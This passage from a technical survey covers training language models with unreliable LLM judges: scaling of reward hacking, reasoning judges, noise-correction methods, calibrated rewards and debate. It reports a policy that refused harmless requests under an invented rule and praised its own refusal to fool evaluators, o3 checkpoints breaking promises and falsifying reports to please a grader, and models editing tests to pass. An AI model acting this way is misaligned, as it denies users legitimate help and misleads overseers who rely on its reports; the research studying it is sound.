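More training data for the judge also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. The best quality each judge could deliver grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of pairs. Returns therefore diminish very quickly, since going from 600 pairs to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow only with log M, because optimization beyond that point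 mostly exploits gaps in what the judge has learned.

The trend persisted when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels. But in some of the noisy tests, log M fitted slightly better than its square root, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies. They had each judge pick the best of up to 8,192 existing answers, or gave more weight to the answers it scored highly. A flaw that training exposes only after hundreds of rounds may never appear in such a collection.

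Gao and colleagues also warned that their formula might fail once policies could actively manipulate the judge, which they assumed their own policies were too weak to do.

### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with modern language models. The reference evaluator, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer from 0 to 9, mainly on how closely the answer followed the user's instruction. The instructions covered a wide range of ordinary requests, and there was no answer key. The team trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scored answers.

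The researchers trained two kinds of judge. A *non-reasoning judge* reads an answer and immediately gives a number, and it learned only from gpt-oss-120b's scores. A *reasoning judge* first writes out an assessment and then gives its number. It learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as the scores, a step known as *distillation*. It then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

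1 − (judge's score − reference score)² / 81

A judge that gave a 6 where gpt-oss-120b had given a 9 would earn 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their outputs properly. The share of malformed outputs, such as those that repeated without stopping, fell from 5–10% to less than 1%.

Each judge then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) using GRPO with eight answers per instruction. The runs lasted up to 1,200 steps, or about 120 hours, and the reasoning judges needed as many GPUs as the policies. Throughout training, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new instructions.

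The policies hacked every non-reasoning judge. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. Larger judges generally delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, much as in the 2022 experiments, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores rose together. The reference score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, reached a higher peak than those trained with the non-reasoning judge of the same size. They still declined afterward, though less.

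### Why agreement didn't predict the outcome

Developers normally choose a judge by testing how well it agrees with a trusted evaluator. Liu and colleagues did this on 738 answers before training any policies, using a measure on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They also trained several variants of the judges to find out what made the difference.

| Judge | Agreement | Reward hacking, by gpt-oss-120b's scores |
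|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | yes |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | yes |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | yes |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | yes |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | less severe |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | none visible |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | none visible |

The 14B non-reasoning judge was more than three times the size of the 4B reasoning judge and agreed with gpt-oss-120b more often, yet only training with the 4B judge produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highly. The cleanest comparison is between two reasoning judges with almost identical agreement with gpt-oss-120b. The policies hacked the 8B judge trained without distillation (agreement score 85.99) but apparently not the distilled 4B judge (85.94).

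The agreement test used answers from existing models, none of which had trained against the judge. Suppose a judge badly overrates a kind of answer that makes up one in 10,000 ordinary answers. A test on 738 answers has a 93% chance of including no examples of it, but a policy that writes millions of answers will come across it and learn to produce it every time. Similarly, the 4B judge in the coding experiments looked good because it accepted more than 90% of correct results.

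The variants suggest that copying the large model's reasoning mattered more than reasoning itself. A judge that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, without imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, did no better than the non-reasoning judges. An untrained Qwen3-4B used as a reasoning judge produced very little improvement, even though the scores it gave rose quickly.

The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. The short, medium and long versions of the 8B judge wrote about 43, 200 and 980 tokens per answer. Policies trained with the short version earned high rewards fastest and hacked the judge most severely. The medium version gave better results than the short one, especially for Qwen2.5, but worse results on average than the long one.

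Giving the 14B non-reasoning judge rubrics did not stop policies from hacking it. gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of criteria for each instruction, and the judge received the list along with the answer. This raised an untrained judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but most of that difference disappeared after training. Liu and colleagues also tried KL penalties at four strengths between 0.001 and 0.1 with the 14B non-reasoning judge, and Llama hacked it every time.

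### Deceiving the reference evaluator

Despite the favorable results so far for small reasoning judges, the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of its answers and found that it consistently refused harmless requests, cited an invented rule as justification, and added a favorable verdict on its own refusal.

gpt-oss-120b gave these answers high marks. Its instructions already told it to treat any attempt to manipulate the score as very poor quality, because the researchers had seen such attempts in preliminary runs. They rewrote the instructions several times to describe this particular trick, and it still worked.

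It also worked on an evaluator that wasn't used in the experiment. On Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The same Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing questions. Of the 28 models the researchers compared it with, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher, at 92.4%. Its score on the harder technical questions was an unremarkable 39.1%. The two Qwen policies did less well on Arena-Hard, which the researchers attributed to their different starting models.

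Judges that compare two answers were no safer. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges to pick the better of two answers, and rewarded each answer according to how often it beat the other seven in its group. Comparing all 28 pairs made training take about six times as long. The non-reasoning judge chose the same answer as gpt-oss-120b 90.0% of the time, and the policy hacked it. The reasoning judge agreed 94.8% of the time, but its Llama policy learned another, even more effective form of deception. That policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder questions, where it was again second only to o3.

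Liu and colleagues correctly conclude that reasoning judges are much more effective for getting a high score from the reference evaluator, but hardly anyone has that goal. The Llama policy hacked the reasoning judge too, earning rising reward with useless answers. Policies trained with a non-reasoning judge exploited flaws peculiar to that small judge, which gpt-oss-120b could detect, whereas Llama trained with a distilled judge exploited a flaw that the small judge shared with gpt-oss-120b.

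Distillation may have created the common flaw, since a judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b could easily learn to be fooled by the same answers. The failure of the judges without distillation fits this explanation, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it, which they could have done by distilling a second judge from a different large model and checking which evaluators its policies fooled. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because the same answers also fooled GPT-4.1.

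*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that deception carries over from one judge to another in mathematics too. Gemma-3-12B was both the policy and the judge on grade-school problems, and the judge had no answer key. In three of five runs, the share of answers the judge approved rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in how many were correct. The share of wrong answers accepted by a Qwen3-4B judge, which had played no part in the training, rose from 35% to 62% in one affected run and 64% in another, and stayed about the same in a run without hacking.

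A second language model is therefore a weak check on the first, even if it comes from another developer. People discovered the deception in Liu and colleagues' experiment by reading the answers, and reading a handful would have been enough. The sudden jump in the reference score after 700 steps was also a warning sign, since ordinary improvement rarely speeds up so late in training.

These results seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who found that a judge was harder to fool when it didn't write out its reasoning. Their judges had the simpler job of comparing a final answer with a known correct one, where reasoning adds little. On open-ended requests, a judge has to work out for itself what a good answer would contain, and without written reasoning it probably depends on superficial features. Neither approach proved safe on these requests.

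### How long a trained judge stays reliable

The policy changes during training, and developers replace their models with better ones, so a judge may grade answers quite unlike those it learned from. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how much this reduces a judge's accuracy. They collected answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems from four older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and from five newer or larger ones, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a correct answer with a wrong answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one.

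They used three training methods on each of three models, which had 8 to 24 billion parameters, to produce nine judges. When trained on older models' answers, all nine were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on newer models' answers. Retraining them from scratch on newer answers raised their accuracy on such answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The gains were smallest for judges that only imitated examples of good verdicts, and larger for those that also learned from bad ones through DPO.

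Eight of the nine judges trained on newer models' answers were more accurate on newer answers than on older ones. The problem therefore seems to be that newer answers are unfamiliar, which retraining can fix, rather than that their mistakes are subtler and harder to judge.

Developers can update a judge without retraining it from scratch. Singh and colleagues took the judges trained with DPO on older answers and continued training them on newer ones. For two of the three judges, this worked about as well as retraining from scratch. For the third, Llama-3.1-8B, retraining from scratch was 3.3 points better. Judges trained only on newer answers were also usable on older answers, where their accuracy ranged from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above that of judges trained on the older ones.

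New questions lowered the judges' accuracy more than answers from new models did. Nearly all the judges were less accurate on questions that hadn't appeared in their training, even when the answers came from familiar models. The largest judge had the biggest drop, up to 10.2 points. A developer who knows which questions the policy will train on should therefore train the judge on the same ones.

Singh and colleagues did not train any policies against these judges, so their figures probably understate the loss in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward answers that the judge overrates, whereas the differences between a new model's answers and an old one's have nothing to do with the judge.

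Gao and colleagues estimated what retraining the judge during reinforcement learning might be worth. If a developer divides a run into k equal stages and trains a new judge before each, their formula predicts an extra gain of

β × d × log k

In the earlier example, where α is 1 and β is 0.5, a policy trained with a single judge has lost everything it gained by the time it reaches a distance of 7.4. If a new judge replaced the first halfway, the policy would instead be 2.6 above its starting point, nearly twice the best that one judge could achieve. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that each new judge is as good on the changed policy's answers as the first judge was on the original ones.

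That assumption depends on the labels used to train the new judge, because retraining can fix only the flaws that the small judge doesn't share with its teacher. gpt-oss-120b gave the deceptive refusals high marks, so a small judge retrained on its scores would have learned to reward them even more strongly.

### Does training teach a model to side with its grader?

A policy can find a judge's flaws without knowing anything about the judge, but it could find them much faster if it had some idea of what the judge rewards. It could also act on that idea even where doing so conflicts with what people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency *reward-seeking* and tests whether reinforcement learning strengthens it.

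It is hard to tell whether a model follows its grader or its developers, because graders usually reward what developers want. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by fine-tuning copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If the first copy then used double quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the 40-point gap would show that the model followed the grader's preference.

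The documents had to describe a conflict between the parties' preferences. In early trials where the documents described only one party's preference, models often assumed the others shared it, so a change in behavior didn't reveal whom the models were trying to please.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They used three choices of coding style and 14 coding tests, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation. On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew over the run against all three, while the gaps among those three changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

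The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
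| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late checkpoint was therefore very honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty and the leadership didn't, and very dishonest when it believed the reverse. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

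To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the leadership and one to please users. The method correctly identified the models that favored the grader and the leadership on all four main tests, but identified the model that favored users on only one test. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where they could pass by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points for gpt-oss-120b with this training and 33 without it. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points with the training and 2 without it.

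The o3 result comes from one run of one model. Later checkpoints might also absorb the documents better or reason for longer, though the researchers checked and found that these explanations didn't account for the change. Fine-tuning on invented documents could have side effects, and the tasks were mostly short.

The grader in the documents was an automatic code grader, not a small language model, so the study doesn't establish whether unreliable judges encourage reward-seeking more than accurate ones do. The Redwood models provide the closest evidence, because their rewards were easy to exploit and their gaps widened. But they were compared with models that hadn't had this training. To separate the effect of bad rewards from the effect of reinforcement learning in general, researchers would need to train another copy of each model on the same tasks, with tests it couldn't edit.

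## Correcting for a judge's known errors

A developer who can't replace an unreliable judge may be able to measure how often it errs and adjust the rewards to compensate. The idea comes from older research on classifiers trained on mislabeled examples. In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues showed that anyone who knows how often each kind of label is wrong can change the training loss so that its average over the errors equals the loss on correct labels.

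Patrini and colleagues later handled many classes with a table of the probabilities of one label turning into another. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) summarizes the two ways they used it. *Backward correction* applies the inverse of the table to the loss, which undoes the errors on average. *Forward correction* applies the table to the classifier's predictions, so that training compares each noisy label with a prediction of that noisy label.

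*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts both methods to reinforcement learning. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) studies how the backward correction interacts with GRPO.

### Backward correction

For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the table reduces to the false positive rate and the false negative rate. A correct answer has a true reward of 1 and a wrong one has a true reward of 0. The judge accepts a correct answer with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong one with probability FPR, so the average observed reward is

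FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × true reward

Solving for the true reward gives the correction:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

The corrected reward is (r − FPR) / J, where r is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it, and J is Youden's index, 1 − FPR − FNR. For a judge with a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.3 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.1, J is 0.6. An accepted answer then gets (1 − 0.3) / 0.6, or about 1.17, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.3) / 0.6, or −0.5. A correct answer averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 1, and a wrong answer averages 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0, which are the rewards an error-free judge would give.

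The corrected rewards are right on average, but each one is noisier than before. Dividing by J multiplies the variance by 1/J², which is about 2.8 for this judge and 100 for a judge with a J of 0.1. The correction also doesn't identify which verdicts are mistaken, so a wrong answer that the judge accepts gets 1.17, the same as a correct answer it accepts.

### Why GRPO cancels the correction

The backward correction shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO cancels both changes when it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. In the earlier group of eight answers, the judge accepted both correct answers and one wrong one, so each accepted answer had an advantage of +1.29. With corrected rewards, the group's average is 0.125 and its standard deviation is about 0.807, so the advantage is (1.17 − 0.125) / 0.807, which is +1.29 again. The cancellation is exact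 whenever J is positive and every answer has the same error rates.

El Mansouri and colleagues' simplest way to avoid it is to use Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Random errors then shrink the average update to J times its normal size, and the correction restores it to its normal size. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training with errors added at known rates.

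| FPR, FNR | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.0 | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction helped in every row, but it only rescales the advantages. The researchers used one pair of error rates for all questions, so the correction divides every advantage in a run by the same number, J. A developer could get the same effect by raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. Noise weakens the effect of the rewards relative to the penalty, and dividing by J restores the balance.

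This may also explain why Llama did better with corrected noisy rewards than with clean ones. The researchers suggest the correction acts as regularization. A simpler possibility is that the KL penalty was too strong for this model, in which case a weaker penalty would have improved the clean run too. The main results only compare runs with and without the correction, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

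El Mansouri and colleagues also developed a version that keeps GRPO's division but replaces the standard deviation of the noisy rewards with an estimate of what it would be under perfect judging. If half of the policy's answers are correct, the corrected rewards from the example judge have a variance of 0.667, of which 0.417 comes from the judge's errors. Subtracting that leaves 0.25, the variance of the true rewards. The variance estimate is unreliable in small groups. If the judge accepts two of eight answers, the estimate is slightly below zero, which is impossible for a variance. The method then substitutes a small positive number, and dividing by a small number can produce very large advantages.

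The researchers tested this version on Qwen3-0.6B, with artificial errors and with two real reward models:

| Source of rewards | Uncorrected | Corrected rewards only | Corrected rewards and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key with errors added | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B reward model | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

Correcting only the rewards should change nothing, because GRPO cancels the correction, but it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points with the Llama reward model. El Mansouri and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that the standard deviation needs correcting too, but by their own argument, the runs with and without this correction should differ only by chance. If so, chance can produce a larger difference than the full method's 2.7-point gain. Gupta and Joshi list the study among those that rest on a single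 random seed or a single pair of policy and judge.

Cai and colleagues apply their corrections after GRPO has standardized the rewards, according to Gupta and Joshi, so the standardization can't undo them.

### Forward correction

The backward correction needs both error rates and becomes unstable when J is small, while Cai and colleagues' forward correction needs only the false negative rate. The forward correction weights accepted and rejected answers differently, so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect judge.

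The simplest weights with this property are FNR for an accepted answer and −(1 − FNR) for a rejected one. For the example judge, these are 0.1 and −0.9. A correct answer then averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and a wrong answer averages 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.6, so training makes wrong answers less likely. The gap between the two averages is J.

These weights are the ordinary rewards of 1 and 0 with 0.9 subtracted from each. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average direction of the update, which is why the method can ignore the false positive rate. The method also doesn't divide by J, so the variance doesn't grow. But the useful signal is still J times the size it would be with error-free verdicts, so the forward correction avoids erratic updates without getting more information from the verdicts.

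Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected. Suppose the checker rejects 700 of 1,000 answers and accepts 300, all of which are correct. If the small model rechecks 70 of the rejected answers and accepts 7, about 70 of the 700 were probably correct. The estimated false negative rate is then 70 / 370, or 19%.

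The estimate depends on the accuracy of the small model giving the second opinion. If that model also accepts 10% of wrong answers, it will approve about 133 of the 700 instead of 70, and the estimate rises to 31%. Weak judges tend to accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, Cai and colleagues' rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, whereas a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

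Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of rejections was enough. When the checker's false negatives depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. The simplest weights only shift every reward by a constant, so a gain this large probably depends on how the method combines its weights with GRPO's standardized advantages. With real verifiers, the corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over the checker alone.

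### Estimating the error rates

Without a second verifier, a developer can have people label a sample of answers and compare the judge's verdicts with theirs. Suppose the sample contains 100 wrong answers, of which the judge accepts 30, and 100 correct ones, of which it rejects 10. The usual 95% interval for a proportion *x* measured on *m* examples is

x ± 1.96 × √(x × (1 − x) / m)

This gives 21% to 39% for the false positive rate and 4% to 16% for the false negative rate. Combining the two variances gives a J between 0.49 and 0.71, so the backward correction, which multiplies the rewards by 1/J, might need a multiplier from 1.4 to 2.0.

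The same sample can show how good the policy really is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true accuracy = (share of answers accepted − FPR) / J

If the example judge accepts 60% of a policy's answers, the estimated accuracy is 50%. When the judge has graded so many answers that only the labeled sample adds uncertainty, the margin of error is approximately

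1.96 × √((1 − a)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / m₀ + a² × FNR × (1 − FNR) / m₁) / J

where *a* is the estimated accuracy and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the labeled sample. Here it comes to 9 points, so the true accuracy is probably between 41% and 59%. That is a wide range for 200 human labels. Lee and colleagues narrow it by labeling about ten answers of each kind first and then spending the remaining labels where they reduce the uncertainty most.

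A mistaken estimate does little harm in Dr. GRPO. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that it only rescales the update, so a developer who estimates J at 0.3 when it is 0.6 makes each update twice as large as intended. Errors can be more serious for ordinary classifiers with many classes. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) warns that a badly estimated table can significantly reduce accuracy.

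The exception is a judge so poor that the estimate of J might have the wrong sign. With a true FPR of 0.4 and a true FNR of 0.5, a sample of 100 wrong and 100 correct answers has about an 8% chance of producing a negative estimate, which would make the correction reverse every update.

How a developer obtains the labeled answers matters more than such sampling errors. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) describes researchers estimating the table with either a pretrained model or a set of clean examples. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside about 1,494 GSM8K problems and made half of the answers wrong by changing numbers in them. The AceMath reward model accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. An altered number may be much easier to spot than a mistake the policy would make itself, so the false positive rate on the policy's own answers could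 be higher.

### When the errors depend on the question or the model

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how much a judge's error rates depend on which model's answers it grades. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, its J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. On math questions the values were 0.52 and 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance.

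Correcting one model's score with the judge's error rates on another model can make the score worse. The resulting bias is proportional to 1/J, and in one comparison it made the better model appear worse with high confidence. Fiedler studied evaluation, not training, but a policy changes as it learns, so a developer may have to measure the judge's error rates again during a training run.

A correction based on average error rates is also inaccurate when the judge's error rates vary between questions. Suppose the example judge accepts 10% of wrong answers to easy questions and 50% of wrong answers to hard ones, and rejects 10% of correct answers to both. A correction based on the average FPR of 0.3 divides by 0.6 everywhere, but J is 0.8 on the easy questions and 0.4 on the hard ones. In Dr. GRPO, the corrected signal is then a third too strong on easy questions and a third too weak on hard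 ones, though the policy still learns in the right direction on both.

If J is negative on some questions, dividing by a positive average strengthens an update that already points the wrong way. This happens when the answer key is wrong and the policy often gives the same wrong answer, which is probably why the forward correction failed in Zhu and Kang's experiment with 50% wrong labels. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

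### Replacing suspect labels

Fixing a wrong answer key requires replacing the label rather than rescaling the reward. Yang and colleagues do this with online label refinement, which replaces a label with the model's own most common answer if that answer passes two tests. The method relies on the model's accuracy rising early in training even on mislabeled questions, which they call *early correctness coherence*.

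Suppose a question is labeled 15 but the correct answer is 12. Each time the question comes up, the method records the most common answer and its share of the attempts. If 12 is the most common answer five times in a row, with shares of 25%, 37.5%, 37.5%, 50% and 62.5%, a straight line fitted to these shares rises by about 9 percentage points each time. After an initial waiting period, the method replaces 15 with 12 as the target if this slope exceeds a threshold and 12 is also the answer that has ranked first most often so far. Otherwise, it keeps the original label.

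When the wrong labels were ones the model would almost never produce, refinement raised the average score on six math benchmarks from 44.5 to 44.9 with 10% of labels wrong, from 38.7 to 44.4 with 30% wrong, and from 36.1 to 44.9 with 50% wrong. Across noise levels from 10% to 90%, the average gain was 3.6 points for these labels and 3.9 points for wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes.

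The second kind of error was probably easier to correct than a fixed wrong answer key. The researchers drew the wrong labels from the model's current outputs during training, so the same wrong answer may not have been rewarded every time.

The method also relies on the same signal as majority voting, which eventually collapsed in experiments by He and colleagues. Keeping the original label when either test fails should make collapse less likely, but the tests measure only whether the model is growing more confident. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the most common answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions. If a model grows steadily more confident even when its answer is wrong, refinement can overwrite a correct label.

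The method compares final answers, so it suits problems with short answers that come up repeatedly. It doesn't directly apply to essays, or to a judge that grades without an answer key. The refinement method of Ye and colleagues is less restricted because it uses a judge to choose between whole solutions.

### A value model that filters noise

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, leave the rewards alone and try to limit the damage when the algorithm turns them into advantages. They return to PPO, the older algorithm with a second network, or *value model*, that predicts the future reward at each point in an answer. PPO computes a surprise at each token:

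surprise = reward now + γ × predicted value afterward − predicted value before

Here γ slightly discounts later rewards. A token's advantage is its own surprise plus the surprises at later tokens, which count for less the further away they are. If the weight falls by 5% per token, the surprise at the end of the answer, where the judge's verdict arrives, counts for only about 8% at a token 50 places earlier. That token's advantage depends mostly on the value model's predictions, which draw on many earlier verdicts. Random mistakes in those verdicts can therefore partly average out, but a value model trained on biased verdicts will learn the bias.

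Zhu and colleagues add two safeguards to the value model. An *information bottleneck* penalizes it for keeping details of the text, so that it retains mainly what helps predict the reward. Two additional losses train it to keep predicting words well, especially words to which it gives a low probability or about which it is uncertain. These losses are meant to keep its representation of the text from shifting toward whatever the noisy rewards favor.

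In one test, the models trained on math and science questions labeled by majority vote. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.4% | 34.6% |
| GRPO | 14.4% | 35.2% |
| PPO | 20.6% | 34.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 23.7% | 36.6% |
| VRPO | 25.1% | 38.1% |

VRPO did best with both models, but its lead over Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B came entirely from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The two methods tied on average over the other six benchmarks. The result for Qwen3-8B is more convincing because VRPO led on all four math benchmarks. In a separate test of the components, the bottleneck alone averaged 38.5% on four math benchmarks, and adding the word-prediction losses raised the average to 42.4%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the value model good at language rather than from filtering.

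The dialogue experiment is closer to training with a weak judge, because a learned reward model supplied the rewards. PPO and GRPO collapsed as their replies grew longer. VRPO kept its replies at about the same length and raised the average score from 85.9% to 88.1%, but its final average was 83.8%, below where it started. VRPO seems to have delayed or softened the reward hacking more than prevented it. It also needs the extra network that GRPO was designed to avoid.

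### Rewards that express doubt

A correction based on two error rates treats every accepted answer alike, even if the judge was nearly certain about one and undecided about another. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) instead uses the judge's probability that an answer is correct as the reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor wanted these probabilities to be well calibrated, meaning that the judge's confidence matches its accuracy.

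Their judge reads a problem and an answer, without the answer key, and chooses between "correct" and "incorrect". They ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results, because language models tend to favor one position. They then adjust the probability *p* with two constants:

reward = S(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

where S is the logistic function. They fitted *a* and *b* on 1,024 labeled answers from four other models and kept them fixed during training. For their judge, *a* was 1.036 and *b* was −0.556, so a probability of 80% becomes a reward of 0.71.

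The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps with the Dr. GRPO loss, so the size of the rewards affected the updates. The comparison judge used the same underlying model but took its probabilities directly from its next-word predictions. It went through the same averaging and fitting. The adjustment turns its 80% into 0.55, which shows how overconfident it was at first.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
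|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Comparison judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The decision judge matched the answer key without seeing any answers. Its lead of 1.3 points over the comparison judge isn't statistically significant (the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1), and each reward was used in only one training run. Grading the same checkpoint twice gave scores almost a point apart.

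Even a significant lead wouldn't have shown that calibration improves training, because both judges had been calibrated the same way. The difference was that one judge had a specially trained component that computes the probability from the judge's internal state, and this component ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often. Calibration can't improve the ranking, because the adjustment never changes the order of two answers. A test of calibration would train one policy on a judge's raw probabilities and another on the same judge's calibrated probabilities.

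The decision judge's probabilities stayed closer to the truth than the comparison judge's as the policy changed. On the policy's own answers, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 7.4 points for the decision judge and 14.1 for the comparison judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor also saw no reward hacking, but their test ran for only 100 steps, and hacking took about 450 steps to appear in Huang and colleagues' math experiment.

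The judge's calibrated probabilities were too high on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on questions it mostly failed, using a version of the reward that also gave partial credit for correct steps. The judge's average probability was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with the answer key. The calibration constants also transferred poorly to code, where only 74% of the answers that the judge rated above 90% were correct. Refitting the constants on 100 labeled code answers reduced the average gap from 14.2 to 9.0 points.

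The judge also had about 26 billion parameters, some 15 times as many as the policy. The experiment shows that a strong judge can replace an answer key in training a small model on problems of mixed difficulty. A judge smaller than its policy would face many more questions that it can't solve, and even this judge was overconfident on such questions.

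## Giving a weak judge help: debate and critique

Debate and critique are meant to help the judge understand the answer it is grading, which correcting or calibrating its verdicts doesn't do. Both assume that a judge too weak to find a flaw may still recognize it once another model points it out.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives an example from programming. The task was to arrange n nodes in a branching tree so that their sizes added up to a given total s, where a node's size counts itself and every node below it. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5 (3 for the top node and 1 for each of the two below it). The proposed program refused a request only if s was smaller than n, so it would try to build an impossible tree with n = 3 and s = 3. A judge that saw no criticism worked through the sample cases and accepted the program. When a critic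 explained the minimum total and gave a failing case, the judge checked the arithmetic and rejected the program.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in 2018 called *debate*, in which two copies of a model argue before a judge and each earns a reward for winning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) argues that the competition should push models to find and explain subtle flaws that a weaker judge would miss. Verdicts should then become more accurate as debaters improve, as long as their skill at refuting arguments keeps up with their skill at making them.

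### One step of debate training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate protects a judge during reinforcement learning. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a judge supplies the rewards.) In this Google DeepMind study from August 2026, a single policy plays both sides, with a different prompt for each role:

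1. As the solver, the policy reasons in private and then writes a visible solution with a final answer.
2. As the critic, it reads the question and the visible solution and writes a short critique.
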